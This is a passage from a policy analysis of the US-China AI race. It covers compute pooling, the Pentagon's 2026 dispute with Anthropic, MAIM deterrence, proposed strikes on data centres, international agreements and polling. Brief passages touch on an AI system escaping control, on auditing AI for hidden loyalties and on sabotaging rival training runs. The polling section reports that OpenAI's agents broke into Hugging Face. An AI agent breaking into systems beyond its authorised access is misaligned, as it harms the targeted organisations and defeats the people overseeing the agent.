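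Even a lawful seizure would be expensive, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes. OpenBrain would receive 30 percentage points of world compute, which is three-sevenths of the American total of 70. The same fraction of the $670 billion that technology companies are spending this year is about $290 billion, which gives a rough sense of scale. If the equipment lasts five years, using it for six months should cost about a tenth of that, before the owners' profit. Compensation normally covers the property's market value, so a laboratory that lost its chips might receive nothing for having to stop competing.

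### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The United States has not used any of these powers to pool AI compute, but in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, a frontier laboratory. Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first such company to put its models on classified networks. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Lawfare reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

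Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until that Friday to agree. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened, if he refused, either to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to use the DPA to get the software without the company's consent. It is hard to justify both, since the first implies that Claude is too risky for the Pentagon to use and the second that the Pentagon cannot do without it.

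Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argues that whether an order is legal depends on what the government demands. An order for the existing model without the two restrictions looks something like an ordinary priority order, though Anthropic could reply that it offers those terms to nobody. An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would force the company to make a new product, which is much harder to justify under a power to decide whose order comes first.

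The administration apparently dropped the DPA threat, so no court had to rule on it. On 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain, and Hegseth issued the formal finding on 3 March. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

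Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled for the company. The law in her case applies only if there is a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that openly enforcing a contract's terms was neither sabotage nor subversion. She also found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

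On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The law behind that designation covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives did not matter. It also rejected the company's free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted over the contract, not Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

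The Pentagon's ban therefore remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

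A supply-chain designation only lets the government refuse to buy from a laboratory. It cannot compel the laboratory to supply a model, improve its security or give up chips. The threat of designation could still persuade a company that depends on defence contracts to cooperate, and the ruling lets the government threaten a wide range of companies. National Law Review's lawyers think the government could now designate an ordinary software supplier merely because the supplier can cut off customers who don't pay.

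Anthropic could afford to refuse. The appeals court noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban. The export order of June 2026 put more pressure on Anthropic because the order affected all of its customers.

The ban also made it harder for the United States to use its own lead. Seventeen former security officials, including Jake Sullivan, pointed out that the Pentagon still wants Anthropic's Mythos model for its hacking skills, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The threat to use the DPA was politically damaging even though the government never carried it out. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the law against American companies would destroy bipartisan support for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic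 Criticism* (2026). The government needs that support every time the DPA comes up for renewal.

### From contract terms to nationalisation

A government that wanted lasting control over AI development could choose among several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who owns the laboratories | What the government controls |
|---|---|---|
| Security terms in contracts | Private investors | Protection of weights and vetting of staff, if the company accepts |
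| Public-private programme | Private investors | Funding, electricity, permits and the conditions attached to them |
| Single national project | Private investors or the state | Which research goes ahead, who takes part and who uses the results |
| Nationalisation | The state | Everything, including the choice of managers |

In *AI 2027*, the government gains extensive control over OpenBrain through contracts alone. It adds security requirements to the company's defence contract, places military and intelligence staff in the company's security team and requires clearances for everyone who works on the models. By October 2027, officials sit on a joint committee that helps manage the company. The president rejects nationalisation after advisers from the technology industry warn that it would destroy the company's ability to produce valuable technology.

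The best-known proposal for a national project came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. The commission mainly proposed long-term government contracts and funding for private AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would keep their laboratories, whereas the original Manhattan Project was a secret military programme. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a DX rating, the DPA's strongest priority, so that the programme would get chips and electrical equipment before almost anyone else.

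The Institute for Progress has proposed another bargain, in which the government would help finance power plants and speed up permits in "special compute zones", and companies that built there would have to protect their technology from foreign adversaries. A company short of electricity would have a reason to accept strict security that it might otherwise reject as too expensive.

In their 2025 report for Gladstone AI, a security consultancy, Harris and Harris say a single project would need strict security from the start and a command structure that stops a few people from taking control of the AI.

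President Trump's Genesis Mission order of November 2025 also invokes the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is scientific research. It directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, where AI systems can help with work in fields such as fusion and new materials. Companies can take part through partnerships, but the order does not merge frontier laboratories, take their chips or set up a race to superintelligence. It could give officials practice in running large AI systems on secure government computers, a skill any national project would need.

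The government can also buy part of a company, as it did in August 2025 when it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Data & Society (2026), an American research institute, criticises the Trump administration for using stakes and other extraordinary powers over the AI industry to pursue goals that the institute expects to harm workers and the environment. Shares can give officials influence without a takeover, but they also give the government a financial interest in companies it is supposed to regulate.

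### Whether one project would be better

Security is a strong argument for a single project. Suppose five laboratories have similar models, and each has a 10% chance a year of losing its weights to a rival. The chance that at least one does is 41%. A single project would be a bigger target, but even if that doubled its risk to 20%, the rival would be less likely to get a model. It could also slow down for safety tests without fear that an American competitor would overtake it.

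Competition gives a country several chances to find a new method. If three laboratories followed separate approaches and each had a 30% chance of a breakthrough in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 66%. A merged project with 2.5 times the compute might do worse if its managers backed a single approach. They could avoid this by funding several teams, as the Manhattan Project did when it developed several ways of making bomb material at once. Officials would also have to choose which company to build the project around. The leading American laboratories are so closely matched that officials might take chips from the one that would have led the following year.

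The researchers might leave too. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit, and he returned within days. In *AI 2027*, employee protests stop the White House from replacing OpenBrain's chief executive. Departures would matter less once AI systems did most of the research, but by then the project would lose far more progress for each week a merger took.

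Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue against centralising Western AGI development in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They think the effect on security is unclear, because the government could help several companies protect themselves, and a single project might make China race harder. They worry most about the concentration of power, which several laboratories can limit by competing for customers and exposing one another's abuses.

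Private competition does not rule out this danger, because one company could pull far ahead without the government's help. A public project would at least answer to elected officials. Much depends on its rules, which Congress would have to write before the project had enough power to resist them.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that developers train the AI to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and that independent auditors check it for hidden loyalties to particular people. They also suggest that the project share its best models with several institutions, so that no official has sole use of them. Congress and the courts could then use AI of the same quality to examine what the executive was doing.

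A law setting up the project could include an expiry date, as the DPA does, and require two officials from different agencies to approve changes to the AI's instructions. It could also let some laboratories stay independent and keep enough compute to test the project's models. If the government took 20 of the 30 percentage points in the OpenBrain plan and left the other 10, OpenBrain would still have four times DeepCent's compute. At α = 0.5, its multiplier would be about 35 instead of 40.

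## How a rival state answers, and the case for an agreement

If the United States merged its AI laboratories, disconnected them from the internet and stopped all chip exports, Chinese officials would conclude that the US government expected its lead to become decisive. They would have to respond, and some of their options could leave both countries worse off.

Political scientists call this a security dilemma. One state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened, and the second state's response then threatens the first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why a rival would feel threatened whatever the leader intended. The leader might lose control of a very capable AI, which would endanger every country, or keep control and develop weapons that could overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents.

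A fast-growing lead also creates pressure to act early. In the August 2027 scenario, DeepCent's two-month lag behind OpenBrain would grow to eleven months within half a year, and by then AI might have made OpenBrain's computers much harder to attack. A government that could tolerate being behind may still act if it expects to lose the chance to act later.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) considers how justified such fears would be. One contributor, James Fearon, doubts that even very advanced AI could disarm a nuclear power. The attack would have to work the first time, without a realistic test, against a defender who can use decoys and move weapons at random. Another, Karl Mueller, argues in effect that leaders act on what they believe. If Chinese leaders thought there was a 1% chance of losing their deterrent,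 they would probably wait, but at 20% they might not. An American lockdown could raise their estimate even if the AI had not changed.

The contributors disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other has, so a fast and transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages developers to neglect safety. A government that raced in secret would raise both concerns.

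### Retaliation with minerals

China's strongest economic weapon is its control of rare earths, 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). It has restricted exports of these and other minerals in three main steps.

| Chinese control | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
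|---|---|---|
| Ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including two used in missile and car magnets | April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths and for some foreign products made with Chinese ones | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

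VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) explains that the December 2024 ban was widely seen as retaliation for President Biden's new chip restrictions. The April licences followed President Trump's tariffs, and the October controls came ten days after BIS extended its Entity List to subsidiaries. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in South Korea, and each side suspended its newest restrictions for a year. China had therefore used minerals to get an American export control suspended.

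*China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which Washington refrains from new technology restrictions and China keeps minerals flowing. The November 2026 rule on rented chips tested that bargain. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, the ministry could have restored its mineral ban by letting the ban's suspension expire, but it extended the suspension. The extension lasts only two months, so the ministry can make the same threat again in January.

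Mineral controls would do little to slow American AI research directly. They hurt carmakers and weapons manufacturers first. In May 2025, for example, a shortage of magnets forced Ford to close a Chicago plant for a week. These industries, which gain little from an AI lead, then put pressure on the White House. Like chip controls, mineral controls encourage the other side to find new suppliers, so they probably become less effective each time a government uses them.

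### Refusing chips and keeping researchers at home

Beijing can also reduce its dependence on the United States. It has discouraged imports of the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, in order to preserve demand for Chinese chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

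Chinese companies apparently still want the chips. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, roughly as much compute as China's entire rented stock. BIS returned the applications without a decision. The companies' requests suggest that the lack of orders from inside China reflects government policy more than weak demand.

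This policy hurts Chinese AI companies in the short term. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay his company's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Huawei plans two new AI chips for 2027 and more for the following two years, but their published specifications are below those of Nvidia's best, as Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports. Refusing foreign chips therefore makes sense only if Beijing expects a long contest.

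China also tries to keep its AI experts from taking their knowledge abroad. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared the experts might reveal secrets, or that the American government might detain executives to use in negotiations. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company held their passports. Such limits protect methods but cut researchers off from foreign colleagues and make jobs at Chinese laboratories less attractive.

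### More espionage

American chip restrictions make stolen models and methods more valuable. A laboratory that stole model weights could make up for months of lost compute within days. ChinaTalk therefore raises the possibility that Chinese laboratories will now try harder to steal weights and methods, and suggests that American laboratories need better security.

There is no public evidence yet of a surge in theft since the November rule. Disputes over distillation began earlier. VOA reports that in September Anthropic announced it had stopped unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Z.AI (Zhipu). OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. Moonshot attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to a new architecture and denies that they came from distillation.

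Chinese companies are also looking for ways to rent chips in the United States and Europe through local firms without obvious ties to China, according to industry insiders quoted by Hindustan Times. A government should therefore strengthen laboratory security and customer checks when it tightens chip controls, or the rival may recover much of what it lost.

### Pressure on Taiwan

The most dangerous response would involve Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about AI and world politics, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

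The game's rules set that increase, so it isn't evidence about China. The nonprofit that runs Intelligence Rising also built into the game its own view that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and is likely to be dangerous. Its staff admit that the game is a flawed tool for prediction.

The rule does have some logic, because a war would probably halt TSMC's factories, and that would hurt China less if it could no longer buy their chips. China is already losing some access. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments of chips to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi while they work out who needs a licence under the November rule.

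Invading Taiwan would be a poor way for China to stop an American AI lead that was growing over months. It would cut off America's supply of new chips but leave intact all the chips already in American data centres, and it would risk war with the United States. A blockade or a threat to shipping would be less risky and might still frighten investors and chip buyers. Although China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race, a total chip cutoff probably makes Chinese pressure on the island somewhat more likely. Nobody has a sound basis for saying by how much.

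### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states can deter one another from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, a government would not launch an all-out project because it would expect rivals to disable the project. They believe this already describes the relationship between the United States and China, because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

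A state considering sabotage would start by spying on its rival's project. If the project looked threatening, the state could secretly corrupt its training runs or hack its data centres, and as a last resort destroy buildings. In the August 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's lead would grow by 15 months of ordinary progress if its research continued for one month. Stopping the research for that month would instead shrink the lead by 10 months, so even a short interruption could help the follower a great deal.

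MAIM can be stable only if states see enough of each other's projects to know when one is becoming dangerous. They must also say in advance which actions would bring which response, so that a minor cyberattack does not start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Visibility is the hardest of these to achieve. Satellite photos can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to design the next model. Even METR needed inside access to see how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. A foreign government without such access might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

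Red lines are also unclear. A missile launch is a distinct event, but a progress multiplier could rise from 2 to 3 to 5 with no obvious point at which a rival should act. A rival that waits for proof may act too late, but acting on suspicion could start a conflict over ordinary commercial research.

Later in 2025, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja published a reply to critics in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They argued that laboratories with many employees and weak security would struggle to keep secrets from a determined intelligence service, and that states have often deterred one another without precise red lines. They also said that states should most want to deter fully automated AI research. That target is more specific than a ban on seeking dominance, but it leaves the problem of partial automation unresolved. Their argument about weak security also depends on laboratories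 failing to improve it.

A government could disperse its compute among many sites or put it underground. Defenders of MAIM can reply that a buried data centre takes years to build and that a rival would probably notice the construction. Dispersal is easier, especially for work that does not need all its chips in one place, such as running many small experiments or AI agents. If a data centre were destroyed, the project would still have its methods and copies of its weights elsewhere.

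The best-known precedent for sabotaging a strategic programme is Stuxnet, computer code that the United States and Israel are widely thought to have written. It destroyed roughly 1,000 uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010, but Iran replaced them within about a year. A similar delay could decide an AI race that lasts months, though it made little difference to Iran's decades-long nuclear programme. However, Stuxnet took years to develop and depended on detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment.

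Measures that protect a lead can also make deterrence less stable. Strict secrecy makes it harder for a rival to tell that a project is harmless. An air gap blocks many of the quiet attacks that would let a rival slow the project without killing anyone, so the rival may have to choose between bombing the data centre and doing nothing. The air gap may still be worthwhile because it also stops theft, but officials should expect the rival to look for another way to interfere.

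Mueller later listed three other ways the leader could keep a rival from attacking. It could harden and hide its facilities so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the rival through transparency and shared technology. Retaliation is a weak threat against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know who was responsible, or even that a failed training run was sabotaged. Reassurance requires the leader to give up some of the secrecy or exclusive access it was trying to protect.

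### Plans to attack data centres

In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres. The closest known real plans are for cyberattacks in wartime. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the Pentagon had talked to leading AI companies about a system to search Chinese power grids, utilities and sensitive networks for software flaws. Military planners could then add the weak points to their targets. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, one source said power stations near data centres could be targets, to disrupt an opponent's AI.

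Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, went further that September by proposing targeted military strikes on data centres to stop China from reaching superintelligent AI first, according to WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026). The Chinese news site Guancha reported criticism that the idea was extremely reckless because it used a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. The US government has not publicly adopted the proposal.

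A single strike would achieve little. Huawei's Horinger site has less than 2% of the Institute for Progress's estimate of China's compute. If China hit Colossus 2 in return, the United States would lose about 14 times as much compute, though probably a similar share of its total. To set China's research back seriously, the United States would have to hit dozens of sites in a nuclear-armed country.

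Attackers could instead target substations, because large transformers can take more than a year to replace. But blackouts would also affect homes and hospitals, and Beijing might not be able to tell whether the attack was the start of a wider war. Many of the chips China uses for its most advanced models are in Malaysia, where Washington can restrict them through export law. Washington has not yet strictly enforced its rule on chip rentals, and doing so would be much safer than bombing.

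### Trading a lead for an agreement

The leader could instead use its advantage to negotiate, offering the follower a guarantee that the gap will stop growing. Its lead also gives it time to pause, but if it pauses alone, that time runs out when the follower catches up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause under an agreement that also bound China could last much longer.

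In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The institute believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on a council that governed the agreement.

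The draft would ban new training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, a model it released in January 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models. The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, because these could let developers build ever more capable models within the limit.

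To enforce these limits, governments would have to find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so the limit leaves a wide margin. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to larger clusters until chips had reliable built-in monitoring of their use.

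AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, proposes a slowdown instead of a long halt. In its scenario, which its writers recommend but do not expect, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have fully automated AI research. They delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public, which lets companies in several countries reach the frontier.

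Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains the steps. Both countries first take joint control of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design or manufacture them. They then trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. They raise the permitted level of AI ability together, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, to work on safety.

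Plan A also keeps a form of deterrence, called "mutually assured compute destruction". If one government breaks the deal, the other can destroy its compute more easily because its location is known. Deterrence would be more credible than under MAIM because inspectors could detect a violation and both sides would know what counted as one. Keeping compute in known places is the opposite of dispersing and hiding chips to protect a lead.

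China has a plausible reason to accept, since it is behind and the deal would put it level with the United States. It is harder to explain why the United States would accept. That depends largely on how long the president expects the lead's advantage to last, a question that divided the players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead, forgo useful technology and impose costs on industry. They think the risk of extinction justifies these sacrifices, but someone who considers that risk remote will disagree.

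### Hidden chips and broken promises

Both sides would worry most about cheating. Astral Codex Ten cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5% of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents in the Institute for Progress's estimate, it would keep 69,000. At the speed used in the earlier calculation, those chips would take about ten hours to perform the 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues would prohibit.

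The project calculates that a hidden effort of that size would still need more than a decade to reach runaway progress. Housed together, 69,000 H100s would draw roughly 100 megawatts, which would be hard to conceal, and spreading them out would slow large training runs. But the estimate depends on how much compute research needs. If small experiments are enough to find better methods, 69,000 chips could be very useful, and the cheater could also read all the research published by those who were complying.

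Inspectors would have even more trouble with research that needs few chips. They can count processors, but they cannot easily prove that a group of mathematicians is not working on a forbidden training method. Better algorithms would also make any fixed limit on computing power less effective each year, so governments would have to keep lowering it or accept more capable models.

Inspection can also reveal too much. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Military and civilian AI use the same chips and often the same models, so a monitor who saw enough to verify an agreement would also see military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through special hardware or watermarks.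 This could make military AI easier to control, but it would not slow automated AI research, which looks like ordinary commercial work.

The United States tried to negotiate from a much larger lead in 1946, when it alone had atomic bombs. Its Baruch Plan would have put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under the control of an international authority, with America giving up its bombs only after inspection and controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had their bombs. It tested a bomb three years later. Plan A avoids part of this problem by imposing inspections on both countries at the same time, but China would still have to believe that American companies had not already moved their best models elsewhere.

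An agreement might also collapse. Astral Codex Ten points out that Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and that the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran broke down within a few years. If an AI agreement collapsed after all research had become public, the former leader would have lost most of its lead. Plan A's supporters reply that governments need the agreement to last only a decade or two, long enough to learn how to control more capable AI.

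Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology to monitor data centres without constant visits would take one or two years to prepare. That is too long to wait once a lead is growing quickly, so a president who wants the option of an agreement has to fund inspectors, chip registers and location checks before deciding whether to seek one. Many of these measures would be useful even without an agreement, because they also help to enforce export controls.

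### What the 2026 talks produced

The United States and China have started talking about AI, but the measures they are discussing are much more modest. Their negotiating teams discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. At the summit, Trump and Xi set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

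Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and allow the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. But Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States restricted rented chips. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This goes beyond a 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. But Bessent described no way to check compliance, and an officer who routinely approves whatever a computer recommends might satisfy the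 wording.

The incident channel could be more useful, especially if an AI system escapes control and threatens both countries. So far the two sides have agreed in principle to explore how it would work, and its scope remains unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They would need to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and who would answer. An existing channel can still fail in a crisis. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

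None of these measures limits training, counts chips or lets inspectors into a data centre. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce is due to expire on 10 January. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation that would "control or stifle" AI. Xi has called for more international cooperation on AI, but he has not publicly offered to open China's data centres to American inspectors.

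## Political backlash: voters, companies, Congress and allies

A government can protect a lead by slowing its rival or by speeding up its own laboratories. Most American voters favour slowing China, but chip controls reduce Nvidia's sales and deprive data centres in Malaysia of tenants. Speeding up American AI suits many companies, but most voters think AI is already moving too fast. A government that does both annoys all these groups, though it needs voters to keep it in office, companies to build the AI and foreign partners to enforce the controls.

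### Polls on the pace of AI and on leading China

In an October 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". The party gap was smaller in a poll a few months earlier, in which 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026).

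Most Americans also want their country to lead in AI, though many do not feel strongly about it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults. In it, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. Among adults under 30, 26% chose one of the top two answers, compared with 56% of those 65 and over.

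RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) shows roughly the same support as Pew's survey, although its result seems much stronger. In RAND's survey of 2,000 people, 72% rated American leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, but a 6 is a mild preference. Pew's total is 77% if "somewhat important" answers are included.

Pew also asked which country was more advanced. Only 12% chose the United States, while 36% chose China and 33% were not sure. A president who asked for sacrifices to protect the American lead would first have to convince many people that the United States is ahead.

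### Whether the China argument changes minds

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that strict rules would let China win. Whether voters accept this depends partly on how pollsters word the choice. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 8 in 10 of 1,001 registered voters favoured careful development to manage risks, and 2 in 10 favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. That wording makes caution an easy choice because it doesn't include falling behind as a consequence.

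Change Research, an American polling company, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. But when Public First, another polling company, asked respondents in an undated survey to choose between two priorities, 43% chose staying at the technological frontier and 35% chose developing AI responsibly even if other countries such as China took the lead.

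The polling group America's New Majority Project asked people how fast AI should be developed, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33%. The survey is at least two years old, and people who answer the same question twice may guess which way their answer is supposed to change. A better test would mention China to a random half of the sample and compare the two halves.

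A poll's sponsor also matters. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, criticises a widely cited AI survey by Blue Rose Research because the survey's stated purpose was to find messages that increase support for Democrats.

An academic experiment avoids some of these problems. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented regulatory proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on either government or companies, and was either national or international. These features varied at random, so the researchers could measure each one's effect on people's choices. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, and the preference was especially strong in Britain, Germany and the United States.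 In China it was weaker and not statistically significant. The experiment did not mention a race, however, so it cannot show how many Americans would change their minds if they expected to lose one.

The China argument therefore moves some voters, but most of the evidence suggests that it does not create majority support for faster AI development. It works better as an argument for slowing China. In March 2025, most of the 2,299 voters in another Change Research survey wanted to maintain the American lead and slow Chinese AI development. The research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on focus groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants supported stronger chip export controls whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Some conservative men feared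 that nothing would restrain China if America regulated itself, but most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

Events may persuade people more than arguments do. In the first round of focus groups, Engagious quoted warnings from the heads of AI companies, which did not convince conservatives. In the second, it described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and it made catastrophic risks seem much more plausible to them. Focus groups are small, and these tested messages for safety rules, but the result suggests that another serious incident could quickly reduce support for racing.

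### Data centres and the November midterms

Voters can block data centres through ballot measures, though they have little direct say over chip exports or research secrecy. In the November 2026 midterm elections, they approved 40 of 41 ballot measures, most of them limiting data-centre construction, including an outright ban in Ohio. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their congressional vote and another 33% called them a "major" factor. 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community.

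Opposition to data centres may have helped Democrats win both houses of Congress. Researchers surveyed 1,000 adults in August and reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* that 48% of people who opposed local data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics.

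This does not prove that data centres changed many votes. Democratic candidates campaigned against them, so some people may have come to oppose data centres because they already liked the candidate. CBS News (2026) found in its exit polls that the economy and dissatisfaction with President Trump drove the result. Its *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted Republican.

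When researchers asked people to explain their opposition to data centres in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, and most opponents were not thinking about a race with China. A government could therefore reduce the opposition by making data centres less of a burden on their neighbours, without slowing AI research.

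On 3 December Trump signed a law under which new data centres must plan to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or build their own power supply, according to WHDH's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. It also gives opponents less time to challenge projects on environmental grounds and limits who can sue. The law may lower electricity bills, but people who lose a way to object may become angrier.

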